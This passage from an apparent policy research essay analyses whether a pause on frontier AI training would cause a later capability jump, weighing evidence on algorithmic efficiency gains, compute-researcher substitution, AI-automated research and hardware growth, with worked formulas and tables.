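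The survey's several hundred graphs are weaker evidence than they seem, because most of the technologies never went through a pause imposed from outside and so can't show how such pauses end. Heninger investigated causes only where he had already seen a rebound, so he has no count of outside pauses that ended without one. The relevant sample may be as small as two cases, the land speed record and Prohibition, and the land speed record did show a partial rebound.

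A reader of the AI Impacts blog suggested that hardware overhangs are rare because progress usually depends on research into the technology itself, which stops when development does. AI may be an exception if its bottleneck is compute, which will get cheaper whether or not frontier training pauses. In that case, an efficiency gain would be as useful as more compute, and developers could use it as soon as the rules allowed.

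Heninger also started from a five-year ban on all progress in AI capabilities, with only hardware still improving. Such a ban would prevent most of the research that creates an algorithmic overhang. His conclusion that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate is reasonable for that ban, but less well supported for a cap that leaves researchers free to work.

### Two steady years or one jump

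Stein-Perlman asks how much better it is for two years of progress to be spread over those years than to arrive all at once at the end. Developers reach the same level at the same time in both cases, so a pause with a full rebound gives alignment researchers no extra time overall. Such a pause can help only if their work on the old model is at least as useful as the work they would have done on better models, or if the pause changes what people do with the time.

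If the rebound is partial, a pause gives researchers more time with the old model but less with the intermediate ones. Let *r* be the value of alignment research on the intermediate models relative to the same time spent on the old one, and let *c* be the share of the lost progress that developers recover at once. Count a year of research on the old model as 1. Without a pause, researchers do work worth 2*r* before the 900-unit model arrives. With a two-year pause, they do work worth 2 during the pause and 2(1 − *c*)*r* while developers cover the remaining distance at normal speed. The pause therefore yields more valuable research when *cr* is less than 1.

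If developers recover half the lost progress, a pause is worth it unless research on the intermediate models is more than twice as productive. If they recover a quarter, that threshold rises to four times. This calculation leaves out the harm that surprise itself can cause and assumes that every intermediate model is equally useful to study.

That last assumption matters because Stein-Perlman expects time to be most valuable near the end, when models are close to dangerous and researchers can see more clearly what they are dealing with. A partial rebound skips the weaker intermediate models first. Nobody knows in advance where danger begins. If it begins around 900 units, a jump from 100 to 300 takes away the least useful part of researchers' time, but if it begins at 250, the same jump carries developers past the threshold.

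Nora Belrose believes that alignment depends on repeatedly correcting real systems, which implies a high value of *r* and so favours steady progress. Nick Bostrom reaches a related view by asking what timing would be best for people who are already alive. For many of the assumptions he tries, he finds that developers should move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He concludes this partly because delay would deprive some people of the benefits of superintelligence, so his conclusion would not settle the question for someone who cares only about safety.

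A low value of *r* is plausible if researchers can still learn a lot from today's models. One commenter under *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* said that "basically no effort" had gone into theoretical alignment, so nobody knows how far it could get without stronger systems. If it stalled, governments could end the pause and let capability rise slowly. Another commenter compared current AI to early aircraft that mostly stay in the air although nobody fully understands why, and wanted progress to halt after each step until scientists understand the strongest existing systems. On that view, stronger models add to what nobody understands, and access to them is no great benefit.

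Stein-Perlman told Belrose that he would accept a small overhang for a moderate amount of extra time. He was more pessimistic than she was about alignment and more optimistic that current research would carry over to powerful systems, and both beliefs make extra time early on more valuable.

The comparison so far also assumes that progress without a pause would be steady. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* rejects this and calls the compute overhang minor, because progress will accelerate far more once AI systems do AI research without humans in the loop. If that happens within two years, progress would jump even without a pause, and researchers would get little time with the intermediate models either way. This prospect also weakens the case for a pause that starts late, because AI systems close to automating research could find efficiency gains much faster than people do.

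A commenter on *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* thought a pause would be useful only insofar as governments used it to set up institutions that reduce risk after it ends. On this view, *c* and *r* matter less. Courts, regulators and inspection agencies can take years to set up, and they can learn a lot from existing models.

### Pauses without an end date

All of this assumes that the pause ends while the jump is still dangerous. Stein-Perlman points out that if a limit on training is stable and nobody can evade it, the gains developers could make without it don't matter, however large. In reply to Belrose, he added that a cap set slightly below the level needed for human-level AI might never have to end, because developers could get the rest of the way with better algorithms and by giving finished models more computation for each answer. Such a cap would avoid a jump, though AI would keep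 becoming more powerful under it.

In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky prefers a pause that would end only when it was clear how to proceed safely. A jump would then do much less harm, because people would have solved the problem that made it frightening. But the solution would have to work for the models that come after the jump. A method that researchers have tested only on the 100-unit model may fail at 900 units, so the overhang makes the condition for ending the pause harder to meet.

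Critics reply that nobody would ever know when it was safe to end a pause. A commenter under *An AI slowdown is better than a pause* answered that developers who carry on don't know when it is safe to continue either. That is logically fair, but in practice a pause needs governments to keep agreeing for as long as the question stays open, and any one of them may lose patience while unused algorithmic gains are still growing.

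The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes a long delay without a complete stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research. If research slowed as much as training, *c* in the terms above would be close to zero.

A delay on that scale has costs unrelated to overhang. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* accepts that governments have real leverage because the AI industry depends on large amounts of compute from a specific supply chain. The main concern it raises is that many international versions of restraint would concentrate power and centralize AI development, especially if they let approved safety work continue. Someone who would accept a small jump for ten more years would still have to decide who should control AI during those years.

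## Would efficiency research continue without frontier training runs?

How large an algorithmic overhang can grow depends on whether efficiency researchers need large experiments or can invent and test better training methods on a few chips.

### What past innovations cost to develop

Peter Barnett of MIRI (not the Matthew Barnett of the 2023 debate) quantified this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 innovations in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, using the technical reports on Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Llama 3, from Meta, and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were among the best openly available models when they came out. He included only methods that the developers had used or cited as an inspiration, which excludes famous ideas that nobody adopted.

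Where an innovation's original paper gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total FLOP used to train all the models in it, including those trained only for comparison. He also estimated the hardware's capacity in operations per second. The experiments behind the original Transformer, for example, ran on one machine with eight chips. He then counted how many of the 36 innovations would have fallen within various limits.

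A limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of the algorithmic innovations Barnett studied, as would a limit of eight H100s, a common AI chip. He concludes that such caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His FLOP limit is stricter than an ordinary compute cap because it covers all the computation a researcher or company does in a given period (for example, 10²¹ FLOP a month), rather than each model separately.

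Nine of the 36 innovations in Barnett's list needed a negligible amount of FLOP. Eight of these are faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations, so researchers can test them without training a whole model. But some of them need many chips at once, and one took the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Eighteen of the 36 innovations took less than 10²¹ FLOP, but only about 12 of those also needed no more than eight H100s, so an agreement that imposed both limits would have blocked about two-thirds of the list.

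Newer innovations also took much more compute to develop than older ones. Among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53x a year (95% confidence interval 1.86x to 3.38x). Hardware capacity grew 2.14x a year (1.44x to 2.76x). Computing power per dollar improved by only about 1.3x a year, so cheaper chips explain just part of the growth. Half of the innovations on the full list took less than 10²¹ FLOP, but none of the eight from 2024 did. If these trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ FLOP, again excluding those with negligible compute, and the median hardware capacity will equal about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress by then, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used for frontier models in 2025.

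It is less clear how much compute researchers needed. Barnett could count only what they reported, which leaves out failed experiments, earlier research that a paper built on, and later work that checked whether a method still helps in large models. He also had no access to innovations inside closed companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and he excluded post-training, which includes the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models. Most of these omissions make research appear to need less compute than it does. On the other hand, researchers use the chips they have, and with fewer chips they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones sooner and look for methods that take little compute to test.

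Barnett's count also weights every innovation equally, so the Transformer counts the same as a tool that splits text into pieces. Half of the innovations could therefore account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

### Gains that grow with scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much individual innovations contribute to efficiency, to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

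In one set of experiments, Gundlach and colleagues replaced the components of a small Transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most of the newer components gave an efficiency gain of less than 2x. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the Transformer, gave 7.9x. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding other researchers' estimates for innovations that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, such as better data, raised the total to only about 76x.

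They then trained models of different sizes to test whether the gains grow with scale. A modern Transformer had about the same advantage over one with 2017-style components at every size, but its advantage over an LSTM rose from 7.9x at an easy performance target to 29x at a harder one. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that even an early Transformer has a 352x advantage over an LSTM. The "Chinchilla" rule, a better way of dividing compute between model size and training data, contributes another 3.7x, and everything else they counted contributes only 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, and the two that depend on scale make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

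The 352x figure is fragile because the largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, and a small error in the measured trend becomes very large when extrapolated to 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has tuned LSTMs as carefully as Transformers. But when they changed the gap between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent innovations still accounted for most of the progress. That broader finding is therefore more reliable than the exact number, at least for pretraining methods up to 2023. They did not run experiments on data or study reinforcement learning.

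By Barnett's estimates, a limit of 10²¹ FLOP would still have allowed researchers to invent the Transformer, which took a twenty-fifth of that amount, and to see that it was good. They could not have learned how much better it becomes in large models. The limit would also have ruled out the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, which took about 10²³ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

The Chinchilla rule replaced a rule Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 that favoured larger models over more data. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the 2020 experiments. In the range Kaplan and colleagues tested, the two rules perform about equally well, so anyone restricted to small models would have had little reason to doubt the old one. Under a ban on large runs, researchers could make the same kind of mistake and not discover it until the ban ended.

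Many ideas do well in small experiments and then scale poorly, according to industry researchers cited in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). Small experiments can also make a useful method look bad. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* found that, in small test models, methods useful at every scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5x, while methods designed for large models made the smallest ones worse. The harm disappeared as the models grew, but a researcher who could train only the smallest models would probably have discarded these methods.

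Researchers under a strict ban would accumulate candidate algorithmic improvements, some of them worthless, without being able to tell which ones work at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues expect that if most gains depend on scale, limits on compute from energy, chip supply or regulation would slow algorithmic progress substantially. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, about a decade of better algorithms may have brought a gain of only 20x, less than the 32x that chips would have gained from Moore's law.

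This history may understate what researchers could do if they had to work at small scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) suggests that past methods favoured large models because developers kept building larger ones. Researchers had little reason to look for methods that help only in small runs, but a lasting limit on compute would give them one. Research would then continue, but some of the resulting methods would add little to the large run at the end of a pause. Those methods would still be very useful to somebody who wanted to train a capable model secretly on few chips.

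### Whether compute or researchers set the pace

Economists treat this as a question of substitution. When a laboratory has fewer chips, can its researchers make up for them with better ideas and more careful experiments? Tom Davidson uses a standard formula for this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note:

pace = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

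Here *K* is compute for research and *L* is the work of researchers, human or AI, with both set to 1 at today's level. The parameter ρ (rho) describes how easily one can substitute for the other. When ρ is negative, each limits the other, so if compute stayed the same, even infinitely many researchers could speed up progress only to a fixed ceiling. There is no such ceiling when ρ is zero or positive.

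Davidson asked what happens when AI adds a great many researchers while compute stays fixed. A pause may instead reduce compute while the researchers remain, and the same formula covers that case. The table shows the pace of progress, relative to 1 today, if research compute falls by 90%. It also shows the ceiling with unlimited AI researchers.

| ρ | Where the value comes from | Pace after losing 90% of research compute | Ceiling with unlimited AI researchers and today's compute | Ceiling after losing 90% of research compute |
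|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | No substitution at all | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −1 | Near the low end of estimates for other industries | 0.18 | 2 | 0.2 |
| −0.4 | US manufacturing | 0.24 | about 6 | about 0.6 |
| −0.2 | Low end of Davidson's preferred range | 0.28 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 0 | High end of Davidson's preferred range | 0.32 | none | none |
| 0.61 | One estimate for AI companies | 0.46 | none | none |

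Davidson thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. Estimates for other industries range from about −1.2 to −0.15, but he finds most implausible for AI because they imply that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster. He argues that such researchers could design better experiments, stop them early and learn from much smaller models. He also points out that better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

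His disagreement with the sceptics has very different implications for AI researchers, but it matters less for a pause, because a large loss of compute would slow research substantially either way. After a 90% loss, research would run at 24% of its normal pace if ρ = −0.4 and at 32% if ρ = 0.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers can replace each other from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, chips became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, compute can probably replace some of researchers' work. Whitfill and Wu measured this response with σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − ρ). A σ above 1 means that compute and researchers replace each other fairly easily.

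They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In one, they counted raw compute and got a σ of 2.58 (the last row of the table). In the other, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs, and counted how many of those a company could run. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers make no progress without such experiments, however many researchers there are.

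The data are too limited to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and estimated many of the wages. They also assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year and final training runs only 10%. A wrong ratio would have little effect on the result if the true ratio had stayed constant, but outsiders don't know whether it did. Even the optimistic estimate is uncertain, since a different way of calculating compute prices lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89.

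Davidson argues against the pessimistic version. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not. Gundlach and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because much of the measured progress may have come from larger training runs increasing the value of existing methods. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed and leaves open whether the compute that experiments need grows in proportion to frontier training runs.

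The effect on efficiency research depends more on the design of the pause than on which version of Whitfill and Wu's model is used. If the pause capped training runs at the size of today's largest, the number of chips would still grow. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year, so companies could run more full-size experiments every year. Even the pessimistic version of the model then implies no slowdown. If the pause instead allowed only small experiments, the pessimistic version implies that research would nearly stop unless researchers could reliably predict from small models how large ones will behave. In the optimistic version, companies could use the same chips for a huge number of small experiments, and research would slow much less.

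### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do a growing share of the research, and no pause on training would take existing ones away. The available figures come mostly from the companies that sell these systems. According to Cunningham and colleagues:

- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.
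- Anthropic's engineers estimated that its Claude models made them about four times as productive, in a survey published in April 2026 with the model Claude Mythos Preview.
- Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Anthropic also reported that Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time at choosing what to do next in AI research, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

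All four figures are self-reported, and none measures how many efficiency gains AI has produced. OpenAI's figure is how much the company spends on AI coding, and a programmer can merge more lines of code without discovering anything. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4x to 2x.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI research could keep accelerating with no extra chips or people. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. For this loop to speed up by itself, the product of three numbers has to exceed 1: the gain in efficiency from more research effort, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms. They set the first at 1 and the third at about 6.5, so the second would have to be at least a 15%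 increase in research effort for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI benchmarks.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If engineers' productivity has quadrupled since then, the gain is about 9% per point. The quadrupling is probably an overestimate, and even so the gain is below the threshold, so the loop does not seem to sustain itself yet. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

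A strict pause would also break the loop. Researchers could still find better algorithms, but they could not use them to train a better AI researcher, so the quality of AI labour would stay near the level of the last model before the pause. Companies could increase only the quantity, by moving chips from training to running more copies of existing models and by reducing the compute each copy needs. A cap at today's largest run would let the loop continue, because researchers could use each new method to train a better AI researcher.

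Extra copies of AI agents may not help much. METR tested agents on speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a language model small enough that researchers could probably still train it during a strict pause. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and spending on them kept producing gains for longer. This was only one task, and the agents' results came from a single run, so a better agent might not level off so soon.

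Even very good automated researchers would need to run experiments. If the pause cut research compute by 90%, an unlimited number of them could not restore the old pace of progress if ρ were −0.4, but could reach about three times that pace if ρ were −0.2. The value of ρ therefore matters far more for a pause that begins after AI has taken over most research than for one that begins while people still do the essential parts. In 2025, Davidson gave a 10% to 40% chance that automated research could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. His scenario depends on AI becoming smarter as the algorithms improve, which a ban on new general-purpose training would largely prevent.

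### How much slower research would become

A cap at the size of today's largest training run would slow efficiency research the least. Companies would lose only the methods whose benefits appear in runs above the cap, so the pace would stay close to normal. It might rise if AI researchers keep improving.

If research compute stopped growing, the slowdown would be larger. In Whitfill and colleagues' model linking compute to time horizons, the rate of discovery depends only on experimental compute and how hard new ideas have become to find. Suppose efficiency and experimental compute have both been tripling each year, and experimental compute then stays flat for two years. Their equation gives a total efficiency gain of 3.2x if twice the compute produces twice the discoveries, or 4.4x if discoveries grow only with the square root of compute, compared with 9x without the freeze. Measured in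 triplings, research would run at about half to two-thirds of its normal pace.

A ban on all but small experiments would probably have a similar or somewhat stronger effect. Cunningham and colleagues summarize Gundlach and colleagues' work as showing progress of 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, so small-scale progress is about 44% as fast on a log scale. Barnett's finding that half of the innovations he studied fitted under a very low compute limit is consistent with this, although he counted innovations without weighing their value. The newest innovations in his sample suggest a larger slowdown, though researchers might reduce it by adapting to the limit.

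The effect would be much larger only if governments deeply cut total research compute, not just the size of each run. In the substitution model, a 90% cut leaves 10% to 46% of the normal pace, and about a quarter to a third for ρ between −0.4 and 0. The equation that depends on compute alone gives about 10% to 27% over two years. To impose such a cut, governments would have to control the chips themselves or ration their use, which goes well beyond banning frontier runs.

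Under a strict ban that lets companies keep their chips, it therefore seems most plausible that efficiency research would continue at roughly a third to two-thirds of its normal pace. This estimate is based almost entirely on research done by people up to 2024. AI systems that do research could raise the pace, especially if the ban begins after they have become better than people at designing and interpreting small experiments.

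## How large the jump would be

If efficiency research runs at a third to two-thirds of its normal pace during a strict ban, the size of the jump still depends on that normal pace. Published estimates range from about 2x to 60x a year. Over two years at the normal pace, the lowest estimate compounds to about 4x and the highest to 3,600x. Much of the disagreement comes from researchers measuring different things.

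### What the yearly rates measure

The familiar figure of 3x a year comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). They gathered results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They used a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its number of parameters and the amount of text it learned from. To account for better methods, they let each parameter and each word of text count for a little more every year, and estimated the yearly increase from the data. They found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, which is a 2.8x efficiency gain per year. Their 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to yearly gains of 5.3x to 1.8x.

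This estimate covers only pretraining, and the true uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests. Anson Ho, one of its lead authors, later wrote in an Epoch AI essay that the formula treats all labs as equally good at any date, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting for this might make the growth rate up to nine times slower. A recalculation with updated data widened the interval to between 1.5x and 64x.

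Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used newer models and a broader measure of ability. They combined results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. They then assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k is how much models gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), because each family used one recipe throughout. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

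That result depends heavily on twelve Llama models. The three families taken separately give 5x, 4x and 20x, and the full range is 1x to 50x. The Llama 3.1 models have an unusually low k, meaning extra compute helped them little, so the formula attributes more of the industry's progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why this family differs, and they trust its result less. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x.

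The highest estimate comes from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025), which measures catch-up progress directly. Scher chose a score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and found the first model to reach it. He then found later models that reached the same score with less training compute, drew a line through them, and repeated this for other scores. The compute needed to reach a given score falls by 16x a year on the median line, and by 57x a year on an average using his own weights.

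Individual lines in Scher's data range from about 2x to 30,000x a year. The steepest begins with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same band of scores with an estimated tenth of the compute. That gap is not evidence that the industry became ten times as efficient in a week. The median is less sensitive to such cases, and it stayed at 16x when Scher removed Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, another model that used a lot of compute. After considering other evidence, he expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

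Estimates published in 2026 still differ. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models from October 2022 to March 2025 and separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5x a year measured between the midpoints of the two periods they compared. In a revised version of their study, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the efficiency growth they can reconstruct from experiments was about 2.1x a year between 2012 and 2023. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay is 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He includes post-training, which most of the statistical estimates capture poorly because companies rarely publish how much compute it takes.

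| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1x | none given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.8x to 5.3x |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2023–2024 | about 3.5x | none given here |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | The most capable models | 6x | 1x to 50x |
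| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x (a best guess) | 2x to 50x |
| MIRI | Catch-up progress, 2023–2025 | 16x to 57x | 2x to 200x (forecast) |

Policy documents rely on these estimates, so their ranges also vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2x to 6x a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives 3x to 60x. The newest paper to use these rates, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), revisits whether AI research could accelerate by itself. Existing estimates differ more on the rate of efficiency progress than on any other input to that question. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs together.

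Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that most of these gains come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining training recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025 in small models, and found that better data mattered more than better models. Their comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it misses the largest change in design. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset. If most gains come from data, a halt might slow progress less than a count of large experiments suggests, because work on data could continue.

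### Why catch-up overstates gains at the frontier

Suppose developers need 16 times less compute each year to match an existing model. A new frontier model trained a year later with the old amount of compute would not necessarily have 16 times as much effective compute, because several of the things that reduce the compute needed to match a model don't help developers surpass it.

Distillation is the clearest example, because somebody has to build the large model before anyone can train a small one on its outputs. Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can make that level of capability achievable with less compute, but it won't let a developer reach a higher level with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher adds that competitors learn from a first success what is possible, and sometimes how to do it. The first model to reach a level may also have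 wasted compute, as Grok 3 did, and later developers can then use less by avoiding the same mistakes.

Other savings come from how researchers measure capability and cost. In the discussion under Scher's post, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, noted that newer models are more likely to have had training aimed at the benchmarks, and that test questions leak into training data over time. He also pointed to reasoning models, which use more computation to answer each question. Scher's comparison of two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba shows part of the cost moving from training to use. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B, released about seven and a half months earlier, with an eleventh of the training compute. But Scher estimated that it cost $38 to run through the benchmarks, compared with $3.40 for the older model, because it wrote much longer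 answers.

Shah still thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress. He and Scher each forecast how little compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match a particular DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher's central forecast implied a 20-fold reduction, and Shah's implied about 13-fold. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how much of such a reduction counts as real progress.

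Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a low score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, fell by a factor of 50 among major developers and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when small developers were included. In the same data, training compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. The best models' compute had grown about 5,000-fold, far more than the 7.5-fold gain from shared methods, and growth in compute alone could account for their whole improvement. The data end in March 2025, early in the period of reasoning models, so methods may matter more at the frontier now. Even so, the difference is too large for the fall in compute needed to reach a low score to be a good measure of progress at the frontier.

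Catch-up could in principle be slower than frontier progress. If returns to extra compute diminish rapidly at the frontier, a better method could save an enormous amount of compute there. Scher mentions this possibility but doubts that returns on practical tasks diminish so quickly. For the first large training run after a pause, algorithmic progress of 3x to 6x a year is the most reasonable starting assumption, and 10x is plausible if post-training keeps improving. Rates of 16x to 60x are better suited to estimating how soon somebody with far fewer chips could reproduce an old frontier model.

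### A formula for the jump

Let J be the effective compute of the first unrestricted run after a pause, divided by that of the best model in use just before it. A simple formula for J follows from the definitions. The numbers below are worked examples, not published forecasts.

J = (C_available × A) / max(C_old, C_cap × A)

C_available is the largest training run that the chips allow when the pause ends, and C_old is the largest run from before the pause. C_cap is the compute cap, and A is the gain in efficiency during the pause. The denominator represents the best existing model, which is either the old frontier model or the best one that developers can train under the cap.

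With a cap at C_old, A cancels out and J is C_available / C_old. Under a total halt, C_cap is zero and J includes all of A. A fixed cap below the old frontier has the same effect as a halt until capped models match the old frontier. After that, efficiency gains improve the capped models and the first unrestricted run equally, so J stays at C_available / C_cap.

The table gives J after a two-year halt, assuming the available hardware does not change. If research runs at half its normal pace, two years of it produce one year's normal gain on a logarithmic scale.

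| Yearly gain before the halt | Normal pace | Half pace | A tenth of normal pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 9x | 3x | 1.2x |
| 6x | 36x | 6x | 1.4x |
| 16x | 256x | 16x | 1.7x |
| 60x | 3,600x | 60x | 2.3x |

Slower research makes the jump much smaller because progress compounds. If research runs at a third to two-thirds of its normal pace, yearly rates of 3x and 6x give jumps of about 2x to 11x. The two lower rows use catch-up rates and probably exaggerate what would happen at the frontier. The 3,600x figure in particular combines the highest catch-up estimate with research that continues as if there were no halt.

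The 9x or 36x efficiency gain from a two-year pause can be compared with the normal pace of AI progress. The compute used for the largest training runs has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x in a normal year, so a 9x gain equals about 0.8 years of ordinary progress. If efficiency grows 6x a year, effective compute grows 30x, and a 36x gain equals about 1.1 years. If research runs at half pace during the pause, these figures fall to about five and six months. Even with research at full speed, a two-year pause would leave developers about a year behind where they would have been, provided hardware stayed constant.

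A low cap can lead to a larger jump if it lasts long enough. If the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in MIRI's draft treaty, and the largest earlier run used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, capped developers have 500 times less compute. They therefore need a 500-fold efficiency gain to match the old frontier, which takes about 5.7 years if efficiency improves 3x a year, or 3.5 years at 6x. From then on, the jump stays at 500x as long as the cap and the hardware don't change. A higher cap would make the jump smaller, and lowering the cap over time would make it grow.

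The formula uses the same A for small and large runs, which is probably wrong. Distillation could bring capped models up to the old frontier sooner. If they catch up at 16x a year while methods for new frontier models improve at 6x, they match the old frontier after about 2.2 years, when the jump is about 55x, much less than 500x. After that, distillation helps little because there is no better model to copy, and the jump stays near 55x if later methods help small and large runs equally. If new methods help large runs more, capped models would take longer to catch up, and the jump would be larger when the cap ends.

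Developers might also be able to improve the old frontier model during the halt. Suppose efficiency gains total 10x a year, including a factor of 3x from post-training that works equally well on existing models. (Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3x for post-training, without explaining it.) If the halt allows post-training, two years of it would raise the old model's effective compute 9x, and the jump would fall from 100x to about 11x. If the halt forbids post-training too, the jump would remain 100x.

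### The separate contribution of hardware

C_available may be larger than C_old. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing power per dollar improves by about 1.5x a year over the long run. With spending flat, that allows a run 2.25 times as large after two years. Companies may also keep adding data centres to serve customers. If the largest feasible run grew as fast as the world's AI computing capacity, at the 3.3x a year that Cunningham and colleagues cite, it would be about 11 times as large after two years. If it kept growing at the old rate of 5x a year, it would be 25 times as large.

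The table assumes that algorithmic research continues at its normal pace, which makes the halt columns high estimates.

| Growth in the largest feasible run over two years | Jump after a cap at C_old | Jump after a halt, efficiency growing 3x a year | Jump after a halt, efficiency growing 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 9x | 36x |
| 2.25x, from cheaper chips | 2.25x | about 20x | 81x |
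| 11x, from growth in world AI capacity | 11x | about 98x | about 390x |
| 25x, from the old trend in training runs | 25x | 225x | 900x |

In the last row, hardware and efficiency grow as if the halt had never happened, so it causes no delay that lasts after it ends. This complete rebound, which critics fear, would require investors to finance chips for training runs that are banned, so a total halt is unlikely to produce it unless demand for existing models is enormous. Rapid hardware growth is more likely under a cap at C_old, since companies could keep training and selling better models. For an algorithmic gain of 9x, hardware contributes more to the jump than algorithms do in the last two rows.

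Multiplying hardware gains by efficiency gains assumes that the two are independent. There is reason to doubt this, because Gundlach and colleagues trace 88% of past efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale) to scale-dependent methods. With such methods, measured efficiency could rise with spending on compute even when researchers discovered nothing new.

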